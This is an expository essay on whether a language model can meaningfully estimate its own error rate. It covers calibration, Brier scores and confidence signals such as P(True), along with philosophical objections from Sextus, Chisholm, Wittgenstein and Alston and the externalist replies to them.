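# Can a Model Estimate Its Own Error Rate When It Does Not Know What Is Correct?

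## What it means for a model to estimate its own errors

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. Because some of its answers to questions are wrong, people often ask it to estimate how reliable they are. Suppose a user asks for the year of the Peace of Westphalia, and the model outputs "1648" and adds "10% chance that I am wrong". The addition is a self-estimate, the model's own report of how often or how probably it errs. Testers routinely request such estimates. For example, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a widely used set of very hard questions with short, checkable answers, requires each model to give a confidence between 0% and 100% with each answer.

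A weather forecaster who announces a 10% chance of rain makes a similar statement, and few people find it puzzling. But the model is assessing its own work. If it could check the year, it could have done so before answering, and if it can't, it is unclear what the 10% is based on. According to an old philosophical objection, the number is therefore meaningless. Whether the objection succeeds depends a good deal on how one interprets "error" and "probability" here.

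### Errors, confidence and calibration

An answer is wrong if it disagrees with the answer key, the record of which answers are correct, whether or not anyone has access to it. A test's published solutions are an attempt to write down that record, and they can contain mistakes. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, used expert review and checks by several models to audit the 2,500 items of Humanity's Last Exam. They passed 668 items unchanged, repaired 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items whose original question or reference answer contained a mistake, so some of the models' apparent errors came from the test.

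A model's error rate is the share of questions in a stated population that it answers wrongly. The population has to be stated because the rate can differ greatly between populations. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, gave arithmetic problems to GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Its median accuracy was 21% on their addition and subtraction tasks, but 65% on tasks with several acceptable answers, such as naming any prime number below 208.

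An error probability is the chance that a particular answer is wrong, and confidence is one minus the error probability that the model reports. A model that answers "1648" and adds "10% chance that I am wrong" therefore has confidence 0.9. Error probabilities are harder to define than error rates because a single answer is either right or wrong, so the error rate over that one answer can only be 0% or 100%.

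Calibration gets around this by looking at many answers that carry the same confidence. A model is calibrated if, for every level of confidence p that it reports,

Pr(correct given confidence p) = p.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines calibration for neural networks and illustrates it with 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. The idea is older. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) applied it to a weather forecaster. In the long run, it should rain on 30% of the days when he puts the chance of rain at 30%. A calibration curve plots the share of correct forecasts against the stated confidence, and for a calibrated forecaster it is a straight diagonal. Philosophers have since applied the idea to self-doubt, in an approach where thinkers treat themselves as measuring instruments that need calibration.

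### One hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives 60 of its answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other 40 a confidence of 0.6. Someone with the answer key then marks them all, with the following result.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Expected errors | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 54 | 0.9 | 60 × 0.1 = 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 0.6 | 40 × 0.4 = 16 | 16 |
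| All | 100 | 78 | 0.78 | 22 | 22 |

The share correct equals the stated confidence at both levels, so the model is calibrated on this batch. Adding up the error probabilities of the individual answers gives 6 plus 16, or 22 expected errors, which matches the actual number. Anyone could have computed this sum before the answers were marked, so a calibrated model's error probabilities also provide an estimate of its error rate, here 22%. The estimate matches the actual error rate for any calibrated model, because overall accuracy is the average of the shares correct at each confidence level, weighted by the number of answers at that level, and calibration makes each share equal to the stated confidence.

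The converse does not hold, because a model can predict its total number of errors correctly while its confidence is wrong within each group. Had the marker found 48 correct answers in the first group and 30 in the second, the total would still be 78 correct and 22 wrong, as the model's reports imply. But the answers at confidence 0.9 would be right only 80% of the time, with 12 errors instead of the 6 implied by the model's confidence, and those at 0.6 would be right 75% of the time. Overconfidence in one group would have cancelled underconfidence in the other. Researchers commonly measure such gaps with the expected calibration error, the average distance between confidence and share correct, weighted by group size. It is zero in the table and 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12 in the altered case.

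The numbers in the table are tidier than real results would be. If each of the 60 answers in the first group independently had a 0.9 chance of being correct, the number of correct answers would average 54 but often fall anywhere from 52 to 56. A count of 52 would therefore be weak evidence that the model is miscalibrated. For this reason, Guo and colleagues define calibration over the whole distribution of questions and use a marked sample, sorted into bands of similar confidence, to estimate it.

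### Calibration without knowledge

If the model instead attaches confidence 0.78 to each of the same 100 answers, it is still calibrated, since 78 of them are correct, and its expected number of errors is still 22. But the reports no longer help separate correct answers from wrong ones. With the original reports, a user who has time to check 40 answers would check the 40 at confidence 0.6 and find 16 of the 22 errors. With the constant reports, the user can only pick 40 at random and will find about 9.

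Dawid noted that a forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, make the same point about a language model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. A model that reports 1 for each of its 78 correct answers and 0 for each of its 22 wrong ones is also calibrated, but its reports separate the right answers from the wrong ones. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, calls these two extremes the useless and the perfect forecaster, and orders the calibrated forecasters in between by refinement. One forecaster is at least as refined as another if adding random noise to the first one's forecasts can reproduce the statistical behaviour of the second's. The model that reports a mix of 0.9 and 0.6 is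 therefore more refined than the one that always reports 0.78, because overwriting each mixed report with 0.78 reproduces the constant reports, while no amount of noise can make identical reports single out the weaker answers.

The Brier score reflects this difference, which does not show up in the calibration error. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The constant reporter scores 0.1716, the model with two levels of confidence 0.15, and the perfect forecaster 0.

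A model can be perfectly calibrated without getting any answer right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has zero calibration error. If the model were always right and still reported 0%, its calibration error would be the largest possible. Evidence that a model estimates its errors well is therefore not necessarily evidence that it answers well, or vice versa.

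Reporting the same confidence for every answer is the least informative kind of self-estimate, but even this requires some information about how often the model is correct on the questions at hand if the estimate is to be calibrated. The obvious source is a batch of answers that someone has already marked. Lin and colleagues tried this as a baseline. They took the single confidence value that scored best on GPT-3's marked addition and subtraction problems and applied it to new sets of questions. It missed the true accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on multiplication and division, and by 31.1 points on the questions with several acceptable answers.

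### Where the number comes from

Researchers obtain a confidence estimate from a language model in three main ways. The simplest is to ask the model for a number. In an example from Lin and colleagues, GPT-3 correctly calculates 952 minus 55 as 897, then outputs a confidence of 61%. The model generates the confidence figure as text, just as it generates the answer.

Another method asks the model to judge its own answer and measures its confidence from its internal probabilities. A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, and a separate step then selects one. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) drew an answer from a model, then showed the model the question with that answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They call the probability the model gave to "true" P(True).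 The model usually has no explicit way to tell that the proposed answer is its own.

The last method skips the judgment and uses the probabilities of the answer's own tokens. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give about 0.65. This is the probability that the model will write a particular string, which may not be the probability that the string is correct. "Washington" and "George Washington" may both be right answers to a question about the first American president, but they split the probability between them, so the figure for either one can be too low. The figure can also be too high. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) notes that an answer's tokens can be highly probable simply because they follow from faulty reasoning the model has just written.

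*Express Your Doubts* (2025) gives a further reason to distinguish the probability that a model writes an answer from the probability that the answer is correct. Suppose a model assigns one answer a 0.7 chance of being correct and the only alternative 0.3. If it wrote each answer as often as its chance of being correct, it would be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If it always wrote the first answer, it would be right 70% of the time. To maximize accuracy, the model should therefore write the first answer with probability 1, while its confidence in that answer stays at 0.7.

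Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that these signals are not interchangeable, since the same model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Calibration also varies widely. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated in suitable formats, while *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that for many recent models P(True) is near 1 whether or not the answer is correct. Whether any of these numbers expresses a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, is a separate question. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) think it at least plausible that language models have credences, but they consider the current evidence inconclusive and doubt that the usual techniques would measure credences reliably.

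### Defined, computable, justified

We can ask whether the model's 10% estimate is defined, meaning that something determines whether it is accurate. We can also ask whether the model could compute the estimate from what it has, and whether it would be justified in trusting the result. These questions are easy to confuse, but a negative answer to one does not imply a negative answer to the others.

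GPT-3's arithmetic is a fairly clear example of the difference between an error rate being defined, a model being able to estimate it, and the estimate being justified. A program generated each problem along with its solutions, so GPT-3 has a definite error rate on any given set of problems. GPT-3 itself has only the problem, its own answer, and whatever it learned in training, and it may or may not be able to estimate that rate closely without the solutions. Even a correct estimate may not be justified. If a model ends every answer with "10% chance that I am wrong" out of habit, and is then given questions on which it errs one time in ten, its estimate is correct but it has no reason to trust it. Conversely, a model that bases its 10% on a large, representative sample of its graded answers has good grounds for the estimate, even if it then errs more often on an unlucky run of hard questions.

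Justifying an error estimate also raises a particular problem when a model is judging itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* observes that doubting someone else's competence poses no logical problem, whereas incoherence seems to threaten when people use their own judgment to downgrade that same judgment. An outsider with the answer key can establish that a model is calibrated, but this does not by itself give the model a reason to trust its next report.

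All sides can accept the error rate calculated from the 100 answers, which someone marked using an answer key. They disagree about what it means for a model to assign a 10% chance of error to an answer nobody has marked. The circularity objection is that a model would have to know what is correct to estimate its own errors, and would then already have the right answer. Externalists reply that the facts about correctness define the estimate, and that the model need not know them. On the subjective view, the estimate expresses the model's own credence and needs no outside standard to have meaning.

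## The argument that a self-estimate of error is circular

The circularity objection has no single author. It draws on several older arguments about what happens when thinkers judge their own judgment, and those arguments support different conclusions. Applied to a language model, the strongest version is probably this one:

1. An error is a departure from what is correct.
2. A statement about the chance of an error therefore has meaning only in relation to a standard of correctness.
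3. To assess an answer in relation to a standard, one must be able to apply the standard to it.
4. A model that could apply the standard of correctness to its answer would already know whether the answer was right.
5. So a model's estimate of its own chance of error is either idle, because the model already knows whether it is right, or empty, because the model cannot apply the standard that would give the estimate its meaning.

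Suppose again that a model answers "1648" and adds "10% chance that I am wrong". If it can check the year, it will find either that the answer is right, so the chance of error is 0, or that it is wrong, so the chance is 1 and the model ought to change its answer. If it can't check, it seems to have no reason to prefer 10% to 2% or 50%. According to the argument, then, a model can't justify any figure between 0 and 1, which is the kind people usually want from a self-estimate.

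### Where the premises need support

Premise 1 restates the definition of an error, and few people would dispute it. Premise 2 is more open to dispute than it looks, because it moves from what the word "error" means to what gives an estimate its meaning. It is still somewhat plausible, since a person with no idea of what counts as rain could hardly mean anything by "a 10% chance of rain".

The Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus gave an early argument for something like premise 3. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* quotes, he responds to the idea that our sensory impressions resemble the objects outside us. He argues that the intellect has only the impressions, so it can't tell whether they resemble the objects, just as someone who doesn't know Socrates can't tell whether a picture looks like him. A model that has only its own answer and what it learned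 in training may seem no better able to tell whether its answer is correct.

This comparison bears on whether a self-estimate is computable, since the viewer has nothing but the picture to work from. But it shows only that the viewer can't check the likeness, and estimating it may be easier. Someone who knew that the painter usually caught a good likeness would have grounds for a guess. The objector can answer that this knowledge rests on earlier comparisons between portraits and sitters. Wittgenstein's *Blue Book* distinguishes criteria from symptoms. Finding a certain bacillus is the defining criterion of angina, while an inflamed throat is a symptom, which experience has shown to accompany the bacillus. Hesitant wording might similarly be a symptom of error in a model's answers, but to establish this, someone must have compared hesitant answers with the answer key. It is much less clear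 that the model has to make that comparison itself.

Some twentieth-century philosophy of language also seems to favour premise 3. Wright (1982), in *Anti-realist Semantics*, describes Michael Dummett's challenge to the traditional view that understanding a statement means grasping the conditions under which it is true. On that view, many ordinary statements would be true because of circumstances we could never become aware of, and Dummett doubted that understanding could consist in grasping such conditions. An objector could similarly doubt that a model can grasp the conditions under which its answer is wrong. However, Dummett was concerned with circumstances that no one could ever become aware of, whereas anyone can look up the date of the Peace of Westphalia.

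Premise 4 is a weaker claim than the popular version of the objection, which holds that a model able to apply the standard would already have the right answer. The popular version is too strong because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. Few people can factor 8,051 in their heads, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 81 × 99 does not equal 8,051, without learning that 83 × 97 does. A model that proposed 81 and 99 could discover its error the same way without finding the right answer. The argument still holds without the stronger claim, since the model would know that its chance of error was 1.

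A model might also apply the standard imperfectly, for instance by solving a problem a second way and comparing the answers. This would give it evidence without certainty, which is what an estimate of 10% seems to require. The objector's best response is that the value of the second attempt depends on how often the second method goes wrong. The model then needs to estimate that error rate too, and the same argument applies to that estimate. Hume raised this regress against human reason.

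Anyone who accepts the argument has to explain why it doesn't also rule out weather forecasts, since a forecaster can't apply the standard to tomorrow's weather. Perhaps the difference is that the forecaster has seen the outcomes of many earlier forecasts, whereas a model typically never learns whether its answer to a user was right. But its developers may have trained it on marked answers, and then the objector has to say that only the people who marked them could apply the standard.

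### Methods and results that need each other

The oldest source of the objection is the problem of the criterion, the problem of how anyone could come to trust a method of telling true from false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* traces it to the second book of Sextus's *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*. A related passage in the first book, which Panthéon-Sorbonne (2026) gives in translation, starts from a dispute over whether the objects of the senses or those of thought are true. If someone claims the dispute can be resolved, Sextus asks what will resolve it. An object of the senses can't resolve it, because the truth of such objects is in dispute, so this one would need another to confirm it.

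The modern discussion owes most to Roderick Chisholm, who describes the puzzle as a wheel in *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982). To know whether things are as they seem, we need a procedure that separates true appearances from false ones. But to know whether the procedure works, we must already know which appearances are true. Chisholm contrasts this with sorting apples, where we can recognize the bad ones by their look, feel and taste before we begin, whereas we are still looking for a comparable way to recognize false beliefs.

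A model that rates its answers by solving each problem twice would face the same difficulty. Agreement between the two attempts is evidence of correctness only if the answers they agree on tend to be correct. Checking this requires knowing which past answers were correct, and the method was needed because that was unknown. Chisholm's sceptic raises this "idle" half of the dilemma by asking why people who can already see which beliefs are good should need a general method for sorting them.

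Chisholm describes three responses. The sceptic holds that we can't say what we know until we have a criterion of knowledge, and can't find the criterion until we can say what we know, so we can do neither. "Methodists" start with a criterion, as Locke did when he required credible beliefs to derive from sense experience. "Particularists" start with things they plainly know, such as "this is a hand", and work out criteria from them. Chisholm prefers particularism, though he concedes that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

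A particularist model could start with sums it thinks it knows and check how often its method counts them as correct. But success on easy sums might not carry over to anything else. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-3's graded answers to addition and subtraction problems were a poor guide to its accuracy on other kinds of question.

The circularity argument gives no reason to think that a model lacks an error rate. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the problem concerns which propositions to accept and how to tell, and someone could answer both questions without a theory of what truth is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Sextus declines to assert that standards of truth are unreal, since that would itself be dogmatic, and suspends judgment instead. A model could also still compute a figure that happens to be accurate. The problem puts in doubt only whether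 the model would be justified in trusting that figure, and it does so only if all of the model's answers are questioned at once. If a few answers are already known to be correct, they can be used to learn how to judge the rest.

### Where whatever seems right is right

Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) provides the basis for a more drastic objection. In section 258 he imagines someone who writes "S" in a diary each day a private sensation occurs. The diarist can't define "S" in words others could use, and has only an impression that today's sensation is the same as the earlier one. Wittgenstein objects that the diarist has no criterion of correctness. Whatever seems right will be right, and that means only that "here we can't talk about 'right'".

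Wittgenstein's remark applies only where the model's verdict is the sole standard of correctness. If a model's answers were like the diary entries, its error rate would be undefined, because there would be no fact about correctness for an estimate to match. Suppose a model grades its own poems, and the only measure of their quality is whatever grade it gives on the day. An estimate that 10% of these grades are wrong would be meaningless. But the Peace of Westphalia was signed in a particular year whatever the model outputs, so the remark gives no reason to think that the 10% attached to "1648" is undefined.

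A few sections later, Wittgenstein considers checking one memory against another that has no independent support. He compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true. The comparison fits a model that confirms its answer by consulting itself again. It suggests a different fault from the diarist's, because there are facts about the news. The reader's mistake is to treat the extra copies as further evidence of those facts. Unlike copies of one edition, though, a model's repeated answers can disagree, and the disagreement may be informative.

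### A faculty that vouches for itself

*Epistemic Circularity* (William Alston, 1986) describes what goes wrong when a source of belief supplies the evidence for its own reliability. Suppose someone argues from its track record that sense perception is reliable. They looked at a table and believed there was a cup on it, and there was a cup on it. They collect many such cases and conclude that perception is usually right. But they know there was a cup only because they looked, so they rely on perception in every case. Alston calls this epistemic circularity. It differs from ordinary logical circularity because the conclusion is not among the premises.

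A language model can produce a track record of the same kind. Suppose it rereads the 100 answers in the earlier table, of which 22 are wrong. It rejects 5 of the wrong answers, accepts the other 95 answers, and reports an error rate of 5%. It misses the other 17 errors because it still has the misconceptions that led to them, and it can't tell this from its list of results. The true error rate is defined and the model has computed an estimate of it, but the model has no good reason to believe the estimate.

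Alston thought that people can be justified in their perceptual beliefs without first establishing that perception is reliable. If perception is in fact reliable, a track record can therefore justify them in believing that it is, despite the circularity. But a track-record argument can't persuade someone who seriously doubts perception. In *The Reliability of Sense Perception* (1993), he added that such an argument doesn't help to distinguish trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones, since a crystal-ball gazer could argue the same way by relying on the crystal ball. Philosophers have since discussed a related worry, called bootstrapping.

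Epistemic circularity affects whether a belief is justified, but on Alston's view it does not always prevent justification. The parallel with perception is also imperfect, because people can check a language model against reference books, calculators and other people, whereas they cannot check their senses as a whole without using them.

### Confidence as more text

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) raise a related doubt about language models' output in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*. A model will state its confidence on request, but they object that "the answer is more text". They think a model has learned how people express confidence, not how often people are right when they express it. All three list the company Duo Dimensio as an affiliation and advocate a different class of model for quantitative work, which may give them an interest in the conclusion.

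The fact that the figure is text proves little. A forecaster's "10%" is also just speech, and people still judge it by how often it rains on the days she says it. The claim about training is more serious, but it fits a model trained only to imitate human writing better than one also trained on answers marked right or wrong. Vandeventer and colleagues cite evidence that stated confidence tends to be too high and is only imperfectly related to correctness. They also accept that outsiders can improve its calibration, for example by using a set of marked answers to adjust the model's probabilities. Their objection therefore assumes that the estimate is defined, since a figure can be too high only relative to some standard. The objection is about whether a model has good grounds for the figure without outside help.

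### Whether the number means anything

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) makes the more radical argument that a sentence has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models can't have them.

Their case for the first premise begins with an ambiguous word. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they naturally interpret her as saying so. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita has still said something false. If so, her intention must have helped determine what "bat" meant. They then argue that the same is true of words in general, because sounds and marks have no meaning of their own, countless conventions could govern them,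 and a speaker's intention is needed to select the ones that apply. The intention may be implicit, so even a child who has no concept of a convention can have it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by describing how language models work. A model breaks text into tokens, which often don't coincide with meaningful units, and represents each one as a vector, or list of numbers. The vector for "bat" is the same for the animal and the equipment. Engineers train the model to predict tokens, and they can train the same kind of network on protein sequences or brain scans. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that any implicit beliefs the model may have are about statistical relations between tokens. The "bat" example supports this less than it seems to, because the network adjusts the starting vector according to the surrounding words, so "bat" ends up with different vectors in a sentence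 about caves and one about cricket. This doesn't establish that the model has intentions, but it undercuts one reason for denying that it has them.

Other philosophers reject the first premise. Semantic externalists, whose view about words is distinct from the externalist reply about errors, hold that facts outside a speaker's mind determine what a word refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine that Lucy reads on an unreliable webpage that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She knows nothing else about Peano, but when she repeats the claim she says something false about him, because she got the name from people who use it for him. A language model also gets its words from people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond that borrowing a word takes an intention to use it as others do. They cite Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark,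 and so no longer uses it for the emperor. Much then depends on whether a model could have even a minimal intention of this kind. Mandelkern and Linzen admit that they see no clear argument either way.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument extends easily to confidence reports, though they don't discuss them. The report "10% chance that I am wrong" could concern this particular answer or the share of similar answers that are wrong, and "wrong" could mean at odds with the historical record or with the user's textbook. A human speaker's intention would determine which meaning applies. If a model has no intentions, nothing determines the meaning, and the report makes no claim that could be accurate or inaccurate. The self-estimate would then be undefined even if a complete answer key existed.

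This argument applies to the answer "1648" as much as to the model's estimate of its own error. If that answer has no literal meaning, it is neither right nor wrong, and the model has no errors to estimate. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say models' outputs are useful because readers supply a meaning, as someone might when an ant happens to leave a trail in the shape of a sentence. They call this ersatz meaning, and accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from it. A reader who treats "1648" as a date can likewise treat "10%" as a probability, and then count how often the answers with that label are wrong. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that the model is estimating anything than to doubt that people can use the number as an estimate. It also has little bearing on measures such as P(True), which researchers read from the model's internal probabilities and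 interpret themselves.

Externalists accept premise 2 of the circularity objection, that an estimate's meaning depends on a standard of correctness, but deny premise 3, that the model must be able to apply that standard. Defenders of the subjective view reject premise 2.

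## The reply that correctness must exist but need not be known

Someone tosses a fair coin, covers it before anyone can see it, and asks a friend to guess how it landed. The friend guesses heads and says there is a 50% chance she is wrong. She doesn't know how the coin landed, but she knows that her guess is right if it landed heads, and that guesses like hers fail half the time. Her estimate is sensible, even though the circularity objection implies that it should be either idle or empty.

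Externalists think the objection rests on a confusion between knowing the answer and understanding what would make an answer correct. The guesser would have to see the coin to find out whether she is wrong, but she can estimate her chance of being wrong without seeing it. If so, premise 3 of the objection is false, because she can assess her guess against a standard she cannot apply.

Her estimate relies on the coin's being fair, which people know from watching other tosses rather than this one, but she can manage without even that knowledge. Suppose the coin may be biased, and she doesn't know which way. If she rolls a fair die and guesses heads on an even number and tails on an odd one, she has a 50% chance of being wrong whatever the coin's bias. A model that picked at random among the four options of a multiple-choice question would likewise be wrong about 75% of the time, whichever options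 were correct. Models don't usually answer at random, so estimating their error rates takes more evidence than this, but the example shows that one can estimate an error rate without knowing any of the right answers.

*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018) treats a probability as relative to the information behind it. With enough detail about the thumb, the coin, the table and the air, a toss might be fully predictable, and its probability would then be 0 or 1. Someone without that detail can still use 50%, even if the world is deterministic. The same reasoning applies after the coin has landed, when the guess is already right or wrong but the guesser doesn't know which. The model's "1648" is in the same position, since the Peace of Westphalia was signed centuries ago.

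### The same reports with a different key

The 100 answers discussed earlier illustrate the externalist's claim that the facts define the estimate. Suppose the model stays exactly the same, but only 45 of the 60 answers at confidence 0.9 are correct, instead of 54.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct, original key | Correct, changed key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 54 | 45 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 24 |
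| All | 100 | 78 | 69 |

Changing the key here means changing the facts it records. We can imagine the model learned nine of its answers from a reference book. In the original case the book is accurate, and in the altered case it is wrong on those nine points. The model learned from the same words in both cases, so it gives the same answers with the same confidence.

Its reports therefore imply 22 errors in both cases, but under the changed key there are 31. The model is now overconfident, because its answers at confidence 0.9 are right only 75% of the time. Its expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, and its Brier score worsens from 0.15 to 0.222. The model itself has not changed, so calibration depends on the facts as well as on the model's reports, and the reports can be calibrated or miscalibrated even if nobody marks the answers.

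Dawid judges a forecaster's probabilities by whether the events happened. He does not assume that each event also has a "true probability" for the forecast to match, and in fact denies that such probabilities exist. Likewise, an externalist does not need a true error probability for each answer, as long as each answer is either right or wrong.

The model can't tell the two cases apart from its reports, because any procedure that uses only the reports has the same input in both cases and must give the same result. If the result is 22%, it is right under the original key and 9 points too low under the changed one. An estimate of 26.5%, halfway between the two rates, is wrong under both. Reading the model's internal probabilities or asking it the same questions again wouldn't help, since the probabilities and answers wouldn't differ between the cases either. The model would need information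 that differs between them, such as a more accurate reference book or some marked answers.

The objector is therefore right that a model can't verify its own calibration by introspection. But it doesn't follow that the model's estimate is empty, as the objection claimed. An empty estimate could be neither accurate nor inaccurate, whereas the 22% estimate is accurate under one answer key and inaccurate under the other.

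### The model as a thermometer

Philosophers often compare people's beliefs with the readings of a thermometer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces the comparison to David Armstrong, who in 1973 likened a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. White's *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009) describes using other people's beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts.

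A thermometer can be accurate without understanding what temperature is. One that reads two degrees too high is off by two degrees even if nobody has a second thermometer to check it against. Similarly, a model's confidence reports could be well or badly calibrated whether or not the model understands what an error is.

Someone does have to know about the instrument's reliability if its readings are to be of use. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, a paper on evidence that one's own reasoning is faulty, sets out the calculation for an instrument that outputs one of two answers. Suppose that a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability r, whichever answer is true. If a user's credence in "yes" was q beforehand, then after the model outputs "yes" it should be

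qr / (qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)).

If r is 0.9, a user who started at 0.5 should move to 0.9, while one who started at 0.2 should move only to about 0.69. If r is 0.5, the model does no better than chance, and neither user should move. Only the users, not the model, need a view about r to do this.

A reliable signal may be a self-estimate, or it may only be evidence from which an observer can make an estimate. Suppose a model's long answers are wrong 40% of the time and its short ones 10% of the time. A user who knows this can estimate an answer's chance of error from its length. But few people would call the length a self-estimate, because the user supplied both percentages. Similarly, when a laboratory tests a thermometer and prints "accurate to half a degree" on the case, the laboratory has made the estimate.

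The statement "10% chance that I am wrong" is different because it already contains a figure that people can compare with the share of such answers that are wrong. It counts as a self-estimate if a self-estimate is simply the model's own report of an error probability. P(True), the probability a model gives to the word "true" when shown its own answer, is an intermediate case, since the model produces the number but researchers decide what it stands for.

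Some people may think a self-estimate should come from the model's own assessment of its answer, as a person's "I'm 90% sure" normally does. On this view, a calibrated model might still be only a good instrument for someone else to read, like a thermometer. White asks whether people should treat themselves as thermometers too, and Roush's *Second Guessing* offers a general framework for using information about one's own reliability. To use such information about itself, a model would have to interpret its own outputs as well as produce them.

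### Whether there is any confidence to report

Researchers often write as if a language model's confidence reports described a state of mind. Keeling and Street argue that researchers generally mean this literally, that models plausibly have credences, and that current methods may not measure those credences.

Researchers who only want well-calibrated numbers, for example to help readers decide how far to trust an answer, don't need the numbers to reflect any inner confidence. But many researchers say they want models to be honest about their own states, and Lin and colleagues noted that a model could be calibrated by merely imitating a calibrated person. That would be a kind of dishonesty only if the model had some confidence of its own and failed to report it.

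Keeling and Street take credences to be mental states that help to cause behaviour and would play the same role in a model as in a person. They set aside models' own reports as evidence, because models learn to mimic human language and might produce such reports without having credences. A better argument is that credences would explain some of what models can do. For example, a model can navigate a simulated environment using text commands and then describe the layout. This might be because it has degrees of confidence about where things are, or because it has learned statistical patterns in language that are good enough for the task.

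Some more direct evidence comes from probes, which are small networks trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement it is processing is true. Probes do better than chance, so the activity carries information about truth. Keeling and Street point out that this doesn't make it belief-like, since a system whose desires happened to correlate with the truth would also pass the test. The result also doesn't show that the model attaches a degree of confidence to each statement. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as criteria for a belief-like representation, and draws on experiments that show the limits of relying on such criteria in isolation.

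Even if models have credences, they may be hard to measure. A model's software picks the words of a reply partly at random, so a model asked for a number may output 75% on one occasion and 90% on the next. Asking many times and looking at the spread of replies reduces this problem, but the spread depends on a setting called temperature, which the user can choose. The software makes the probability of each token proportional to e^(x/T), where x is the model's raw score for the token and T is the temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1 one answer has probability 0.8 and the only alternative has 0.2, which is odds of 4 to 1. At temperature 0.5 the odds become 16 to 1 and the first answer's probability rises to 0.94. At temperature 2 the odds become 2 to 1 and its probability falls to 0.67. If the model has a credence in the answer, that credence presumably doesn't change when a user adjusts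 the temperature.

Keeling and Street suggest fixing the temperature at the value used in training, typically 1, and sampling from all possible tokens. This would remove the distortion, but they still see no positive reason to think the spread of answers reveals the model's credence.

They are more doubtful about reading credences from the probabilities of single words, because credences concern propositions. Suppose someone asks a model whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and it gives 0.70 to "yes" and its synonyms, 0.10 to "no" and its synonyms, 0.12 to "probably", and the rest to irrelevant words. We could take its credence to be 0.70, or count only "yes" and "no" and get 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875. Both figures ignore "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the question, and there is no obvious way to combine a 0.12 chance of saying "probably" with a 0.70 chance of saying "yes".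 Rewording the question can also change all of these probabilities.

These are good reasons for caution about what a model believes, but they do little to weaken the externalist reply. Each method produces numbers that can be well or poorly calibrated, whether or not they measure a credence. The same model at two temperatures is like two thermometers, one of which may be more accurate. The doubts matter much more to anyone who thinks an estimate gets its meaning from the credence it expresses.

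### One answer, many populations

The externalist reply has a more serious limit when the estimate concerns a single answer. Dawid's example is Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. We could take his risk of failing to be the share of his other exams that he fails, or the share of other students who fail statistics. If we have no information that distinguishes one exam from another or one student from another, either figure seems reasonable. They will usually differ, because one reflects Karl's ability and the other reflects the difficulty of the exam. Using both kinds of information would be better, but Dawid thinks it far from obvious how. With a language model's answer, we face the same choice between the model's error rate on other questions and other models' error rate on this question.

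The problem remains if we consider only one model. Suppose a model got 50 of 1,000 questions that ask for a date wrong (5%) and 40 of 200 questions about the seventeenth century wrong (20%). "When was the Peace of Westphalia signed?" belongs to both sets. Both error rates are facts about the model, but the answer key doesn't determine which one is the chance that its answer, "1648", is wrong.

The obvious remedy is to look at the questions that belong to both sets. Suppose there are 50 of them. Given only the two overall rates, anywhere from 0 to 40 of the 50 answers could be wrong, an error rate of 0% to 80%, so someone would have to check the marks for these 50 in particular. If 6 are wrong, the rate is 12%, and neither 5% nor 20% was a good estimate for this group.

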